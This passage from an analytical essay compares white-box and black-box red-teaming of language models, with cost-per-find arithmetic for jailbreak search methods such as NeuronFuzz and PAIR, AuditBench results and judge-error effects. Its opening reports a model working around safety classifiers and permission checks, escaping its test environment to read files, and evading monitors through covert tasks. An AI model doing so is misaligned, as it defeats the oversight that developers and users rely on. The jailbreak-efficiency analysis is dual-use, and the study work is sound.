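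Developers have started to examine internals before they release a model. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, included such an analysis. According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary, features related to rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation were regularly active when the model misbehaved, even if its written reasoning showed no sign of them.

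Anthropic also checked whether the model internally recognised that it was being tested. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that researchers looked for signs of this awareness that the model had not put into words, then suppressed them to see whether its behaviour changed. A red team has good reason to run this check, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will still pass.

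These methods can show that a bad action was probably not an innocent mistake, which auditors can't always tell from a transcript. But the researchers looked for concepts they already considered worrying, so the analysis was closer to directed fuzzing than to an open-ended search.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes white-box analysis in its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is, but the incidents in its executive summary were found by other means. Monitoring of internal use found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. An outside tester saw the model exploit a vulnerability to read files outside its test environment.

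The same summary gives a reason to keep working on internal methods. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If written reasoning becomes less informative, activations could become more valuable by comparison. The card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also has a separate section on white-box analysis.

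System cards can't provide a success rate like AuditBench's, because nobody knows how many hidden behaviours a real model has. Finding a behaviour with a tool that uses model internals also doesn't show that auditors would have missed it without the tool.

### Planted behaviours and immature tools

The experiments with known answers all use planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than natural ones. *Diff Mining* cites researchers who argue that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect. The revised secret-word experiment directly supports this objection, since adding unrelated training data removed the internal methods' advantage.

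The objection applies most strongly to the document-trained models. On natural behaviours, the 6.7-point gain from AuditBench's internal tools and the larger gains from weight diffing might both shrink or disappear. The 86.6% success rate for text completion might too, if that method works by getting models to reproduce their training documents. In the blind game, the winning teams relied on a small set of documents that explained everything, which a real developer might not have. It's less clear whether internal or black-box tools would lose more. The poor results on AuditBench's hardest models would probably not improve, because natural behaviours may leave even fewer traces.

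AuditBench also contained one unplanned behaviour. A mistake in the training data caused some models to continue past the end of a reply and write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this from the outputs alone, by having a language model read 11,060 audit transcripts. They then corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. This was a single case, and the fault was obvious.

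Another objection is that the interpretability tools were too immature for a fair test. AuditBench's SAE came from the original Llama model, so it may have had no feature for something a target learned later. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle also returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts in every investigation, so the agent couldn't use them to examine a suspicious-looking reply, which is how the SAE had been most useful in the omelette example. But the agent could steer the varied-prompt tools with hints.

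Better tools or a more capable agent could therefore change AuditBench's ranking. Sheshadri and colleagues say that further work on the tools would probably improve their results, and that the gap may narrow as agents improve. But a stronger agent would also make better use of black-box tools. The auditor needs better prompts, rather than a better SAE, for a model that can refuse a question without using its secret and for the Gemma model whose assumption rarely affected its replies.

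The best-performing tools already generate varied prompts, so a natural next experiment would be to read the target's activations on each one. The auxiliary model could then write more prompts like those that activated unusual features, as in a fuzzing loop. None of AuditBench's 13 configurations did this. Testing the same prompt generator with and without the activations would show whether internal feedback helps an auditor find a failure that nobody has described in advance.

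## When guidance repays its cost

A red team that finds failures with the help of internal feedback might have found more by trying unguided prompts for the same amount of time. Whether guidance is worthwhile depends on how long each attempt takes, how often it succeeds and how many failures the team needs.

### The cost of one find

If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, the team needs 1/p attempts per find. A guided method also has a setup cost S, such as the time to train a probe, which the team can share over all n of its finds:

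cost per find = c/p + S/n

Suppose a tester wants recipes in which a cooking assistant forgets an allergy warning. Random prompts take one minute each and 1% of them work, so finding one such recipe takes 100 minutes on average. A guided method takes three minutes per attempt and works 10% of the time, so it finds one every 30 minutes on average, but it needs seven hours of setup. It saves 70 minutes per recipe, which makes up for the setup time after six recipes. A tester who needs only three would finish sooner with random prompts.

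Ignoring setup costs, guidance that triples the cost of an attempt is worthwhile only if it more than triples the chance of success. Guidance that lowers that chance, as some of AuditBench's internal tools did, raises the average cost of each success even if the tool is free to use.

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* uses similar accounting for ordinary fuzzing, with a cost per iteration, a one-time cost for infrastructure, and a cost for managing each bug. For a red team, the last cost would include the time a person spends reading a reply and deciding whether it is a real failure.

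### When random testing beats a systematic method

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculated how much time a systematic method can take per test before random testing becomes the better choice. Their model divides a program's inputs into groups in which either every input reveals the same error or none does. Random testing takes one unit of time per test and often repeats a group. The systematic method never does, but its analysis raises the time to c units per test.

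With 100 groups of equal size and c = 2, the systematic method runs 40 tests in 80 units of time and reaches 40 groups, while random testing runs 80 tests and reaches about 55. By 160 units, both have reached about 80 groups. After that, the systematic method leads because most random tests land in groups that random testing has already reached.

With k equal groups, random testing needs about −k·ln(1 − x) units to reach a share x of them, and the systematic method needs c·k·x. They take equally long when

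c = −ln(1 − x) / x

For 90% of the groups, this gives about 2.6. Unequal groups can give the systematic method more room, but Böhme and Paul show that for any program, and any x above about 63%, c can't exceed roughly

1 / (e·x·(1 − x))

where x is now the share of inputs in groups that the tests have reached. At 90% the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test has to take less than 41. In their experiments, the systematic method had to be significantly faster than this limit suggests.

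The limit on time per guided test is much looser when the goal is to find rare errors in a fixed time, which favours guidance for models that seldom fail. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of inputs, and each failing group makes up one in 100,000 inputs. If a random test takes one unit of time, 1,000 units give random testing about a 1% chance of hitting any particular failing group. A systematic method that takes 100 units per test can run only ten tests in that time, but it also has a 1% chance because each test covers a different group.

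However, the systematic method in this model is an ideal. It starts with the inputs divided into groups that each behave uniformly, and no coverage criterion for neural networks comes close to providing such a division. The model also assumes that errors are deterministic and that the tester can't tell in advance which groups will fail. NeuronFuzz's alarm score is a guess at which groups will fail, so these limits apply better to coverage-guided search than to directed search.

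Böhme and Paul also propose a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches to the systematic method once the systematic method is likely to find more errors per unit of time. Across 24,000 simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or beat it.

### Each new bug costs more than the last

The chance of success also falls during a search, because the easy failures usually come first. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured this effect by running AFL and libFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time, but to find more bugs in the same time, it needs exponentially more machines, perhaps twice as many for each additional bug.

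They illustrate this with a company whose fuzzer no longer finds bugs when run on 25,000 machines. The company runs it on 100 times as many, or 2.5 million, for a month, then fixes the five critical bugs it finds. An attacker who wants to find another five in a month would need about 100 times more machines than that, or 250 million.

Böhme and Falk simulated larger fleets of machines by dividing the times in logs of real fuzzing runs by 2, 4, 8 and so on. This assumes that the machines share their results instantly. Real machines lose some time to coordination, so a real fleet would take longer than the simulation estimates.

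If each new bug doubles the number of attempts needed, a fuzzer that becomes four times as fast finds only two more bugs in the same time. Speed alone therefore helps little late in a search. Guidance could help more if it makes rare failures more likely to come up. Böhme and Falk studied ordinary programs, and language models may not follow the same pattern, but the distinction between old and new bugs matters for both. A red team that counts every request one trick works on as a new find is mostly finding the same weakness again, which takes little work.

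### NeuronFuzz's timings

Xu and colleagues measured how long NeuronFuzz and its baselines took to find a working jailbreak, but averaged the times over successful searches only. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR averaged 44.7 seconds and NeuronFuzz 72.5. This comparison favors PAIR because it leaves out the time spent on failed searches, and PAIR succeeded on only 43% of requests, compared with 96% for NeuronFuzz.

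Xu and colleagues don't report how long failed searches took. If failed searches took as long as successful ones, the time per find is the average search time divided by the success rate. That is 104 seconds for PAIR (44.7/0.43) and 76 seconds for NeuronFuzz (72.5/0.96).

NeuronFuzz saves 28 seconds per find, but someone first has to build its alarm score. This took an average of 18 minutes 32 seconds over five models, so NeuronFuzz needs about 39 finds to save as much time as the build took. For GPT-OSS-20B, the build took 21 minutes 10 seconds, which requires about 45 finds.

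The assumption about failed searches is probably too kind to PAIR. Its successful searches on GPT-OSS-20B used 18.6 queries on average, while a failed search continues until it reaches a limit of 90. NeuronFuzz runs for a fixed number of rounds and generates a reply only at the end, so its failures should take about as long as its successes. If t₁ is the time for a successful search and t₂ the time for a failed one, then

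time per find = t₁ + t₂ × (1 − p)/p

If PAIR's time rises in proportion to its number of queries, a failed search takes 216 seconds and each find requires 331 seconds. NeuronFuzz then makes up for its setup time after only five finds. But PAIR can run many conversations in parallel, so its time may rise more slowly than its number of queries. The true break-even point is probably between the two estimates. The table repeats both calculations for the other models, using each model's setup time.

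| Model | PAIR, failures take as long as successes | PAIR, failures use all 90 queries | NeuronFuzz | Finds needed to repay setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 46 s | 59 s | 64 s | Never repaid |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54 s | 54 s | 62 s | Never repaid |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63 s | 114 s | 51 s | 17 to 81 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 104 s | 331 s | 76 s | 5 to 45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 158 s | 461 s | 74 s | 3 to 11 |

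On DeepSeek-R1-14B and Gemma-3-4B, PAIR costs less than guidance under either assumption, even when the cost of setting up guidance is excluded. Both models are easy to jailbreak, so there are few failed attempts for guidance to prevent. On the two most resistant models, guidance soon saves enough to cover its setup cost.

A team that wants a working jailbreak for every request might do best with a hybrid like Böhme and Paul's. On DeepSeek-R1-14B, the team could run PAIR on all 100 requests and use NeuronFuzz only for the six that PAIR missed. Including setup, this would take 96 to 116 minutes, compared with 124 for NeuronFuzz alone. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR would miss 57 requests, and running it first would waste time.

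These estimates are rough. PAIR's 43% comes from 100 requests, so its true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 33% to 53%. Under the first assumption, that uncertainty alone widens the break-even point on GPT-OSS-20B from 45 finds to a range of about 20 to 140.

The setup times also cover only computation. If adapting NeuronFuzz to a new model took an engineer 16 hours longer than setting up PAIR, and an hour of the engineer's time cost only as much as an hour of computing, NeuronFuzz would need another 2,000 finds on GPT-OSS-20B to make up for the extra time under the first assumption, or about 225 under the second. A developer that tests many similar models could spread this work across them, but a team that audits one model might never make up for it.

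### What a fair comparison needs

Software researchers have already made many of the mistakes that could distort such comparisons. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. They then compared AFL with AFLFast, a modified version, using more than 50,000 CPU hours to see whether such problems could lead to wrong conclusions.

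In one pair of runs on nm, AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast about 800. Over 30 runs, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, so a researcher who ran each fuzzer once could have wrongly concluded that AFL was better. Run length also mattered. On an image converter, AFL had found no crashes after 13 hours and AFLFast nearly 40, but after 24 hours the totals were 39 and 52.

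The choice of seeds could erase AFLFast's advantage over AFL. Starting from an empty seed, AFLFast found more than 1,000 inputs that crashed nm. Starting from a small non-empty seed, it found 24 and AFL found 23. Red teams face the same problem with starting templates, since a guided method may look good only because the baseline began with worse templates.

Klees and colleagues recommend repeated runs, statistical tests, several sets of seeds and runs of at least 24 hours. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 later fuzzing papers in *SoK* and found that 63% still used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. Tests also need enough runs to be useful. With three runs per fuzzer, the most common test can't reach the usual 5% threshold even if every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other.

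Four of the 150 papers did not count the new method's preprocessing time. A comparison that leaves out the time needed to train a probe or a sparse autoencoder gives the guided method the same advantage. Xu and colleagues report the setup time for NeuronFuzz, but separately from its time per find. They did not repeat the searches, and their discovery rates and times have no error bars. A difference in discovery rate as large as 96% versus 48% is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of a few seconds in search time could be.

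Baselines need as much tuning as the new method. Xu and colleagues ran PAIR with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a 2023 model, as the attacker, and a newer one might succeed more often. By the formula, if PAIR's success rate on GPT-OSS-20B rose from 43% to 60% with no change in running time, its time per find would fall to 75 seconds under the first assumption, about the same as NeuronFuzz's.

The comparison should also include a control with no guidance but the same seeds, mutations and amount of compute. NeuronFuzz's ablations come close to this, but only on one model. Another useful control replaces the internal signal with a random one that takes just as long to compute, which separates the effect of the signal's information from the effects of the rest of the method.

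### Counting distinct failures

Fuzzers often count crashes as "unique" based on the code that each input ran. Klees and colleagues checked these counts for a program called cxxfilt by applying the developers' later fixes one at a time. Nine fixes stopped all 57,142 supposedly unique crashes. AFLFast had many more unique crashes than AFL, but it was only slightly more likely to find more bugs in a given run.

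MemLock, a fuzzer that uses memory consumption as feedback, reported significantly more unique crashes than AFL on three programs. But when Schloegel and colleagues traced the crashes to their causes, they saw that AFL had found four bugs and MemLock three.

A language model has no list of past fixes that would show which jailbreaks share a cause. A developer could approximate one by training the model to resist one jailbreak and counting how many others stop working. This would take more effort than grouping prompts by their wording, but wording can mislead. Two prompts with no phrase in common may exploit the same weakness, and a small edit to a prompt can make it exploit a different one.

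Training an attacker can make the problem worse. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that an attacker model's attacks became less diverse as it trained on a reward that counted only success. Changes in attack length explained part of the decline, and the experiments used one attacker and one target. Still, the finding fits the incentive, since such a reward scores a repeated trick as highly as a new one and so doesn't encourage exploration.

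### How judge errors change the result

Most of these comparisons rely on a judge model to decide which replies are failures. If the judge recognises a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable replies, then

reported rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose guidance doubles the real failure rate from 2% to 4%, and the judge flags 90% of real failures (s) and 5% of non-failures (f). The reported rate then rises from 6.7% to 8.4%, an increase of only about a quarter. In the unguided run, nearly three-quarters of the reported failures are false positives.

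Errors also accumulate when a method can try many times. Suppose a search generates 90 replies, none of them harmful, and the judge has the 2.7% error rate of GPTFuzzer's classifier. If it errs independently on each reply, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.973⁹⁰ ≈ 92%

A method that generates only one reply would have a false success 2.7% of the time. Real errors are correlated, because a judge that classifies one refusal correctly will probably classify similar ones correctly too. But the bias favours methods that generate many replies, so it would make NeuronFuzz look worse than it is.

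Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by using two classifiers, but nobody reviews a reply that both get wrong, and two classifiers built for the same purpose may share some mistakes. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, people checked only replies that the judge had flagged, so the check measured false alarms but not missed failures. To estimate both, people would also have to read a random sample of the replies the judge had passed.

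Checking replies by hand can take longer than the search. At GPTFuzzer's error rate on GPT-OSS-20B, there are about eight false alarms for each real failure. A person who spends two minutes on each flagged reply would then need about 17 minutes per confirmed failure, compared with 76 seconds of computing for NeuronFuzz.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

Several recent studies compare attacks at equal resource use, but they measure it differently. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts target calls, meaning replies that the target model generates, which suits an outsider with limited access to a company's model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts arithmetic operations, which suits a developer who pays for the hardware. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps each attack's original budget and plots success against tokens per query.

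The choice of measure matters for internal guidance. NeuronFuzz makes one target call per search, so it would appear to use almost no compute by He and colleagues' measure, even though it runs many prompts through prefill to choose the final one. A count of operations would include the prefill work.

He and colleagues tested 11 black-box attacks with up to 100 calls to the target model per request and found that the ranking depended on how many calls were allowed. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a method that uses a language model to search a tree of possible prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for random perturbations of the request. At 100 calls, random perturbation succeeded on 96% and the tree search on 91.5%. Averaged over five models, random perturbation succeeded on 81.3% of requests and beat six of the seven methods driven by a language model or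 a genetic search.

A single classifier judged all these replies, so false successes could have inflated the results at 100 calls. The classifier seems to have rarely mistaken ordinary refusals for successes. On the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, one method failed on all 200 requests, so the classifier marked none of the 20,000 replies as a success. It may still have misclassified more unusual replies, such as those that start to comply but contain nothing useful.

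Gradient search did poorly in Ehghaghi and colleagues' comparison. They ran GCG, which is a gradient search, PAIR and a set of fixed templates with ten random seeds each, and measured the computation needed to succeed on half of the requests. Templates needed the least on all nine models where they ran all three. GCG needed more than PAIR wherever both reached 50%, and on Qwen2.5-7B it took about ten times as much computation as PAIR and 18 times as much as templates. But each attack had at most ten steps, which is very few for GCG. GCG also targets the model's output, and Winninger and colleagues found that searches targeting an early or middle layer can be much faster.

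White-box methods don't always take more computation than prompt-only attacks. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) reports that a steering method on Llama-2-7B-Chat took less or comparable computation per success, even counting the passes it makes inside the model.

Reinforcement learning can produce attackers that make better use of each query. *GPT-Red* (2026) compares an attacker that revises its prompts after testing them on the target with one that uses the same number of queries on independent attempts. Revision worked better, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. Results from He and colleagues seem to conflict with this, but they used a small general-purpose model to write the attack prompts. Feedback may be worth using only when the attacker is good enough to learn from it.

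*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) considers gradient, reinforcement-learning, search-based and human attacks. It calls current gradient attacks unreliable and notes that people often do better than automated methods when defences change. That judgement is about effectiveness, but an hour of an expert's time costs far more than an hour on one processor.

NeuronFuzz's largest reported gain was on GPT-OSS-20B. When He and colleagues tested that model, PAIR succeeded on 41% of their requests, close to the 43% that Xu and colleagues measured. Random perturbation succeeded on 92%, and having a language model rewrite each request succeeded on 99.5%, with an average of about three calls to the target model. The two studies used different requests and judges, so these rates aren't directly comparable with NeuronFuzz's 96%. But PAIR scored similarly in both, which suggests that it was a weak baseline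 for this model.

Random perturbation needed about 40 target calls per find. In Xu and colleagues' tests, PAIR took about 2.4 seconds per query, including the time its attacker model spent writing prompts. At that speed, 40 calls would take about 97 seconds, and perturbation would probably be faster because it needs no attacker model. NeuronFuzz, at 76 seconds, might therefore save little or no time, even before counting its setup.
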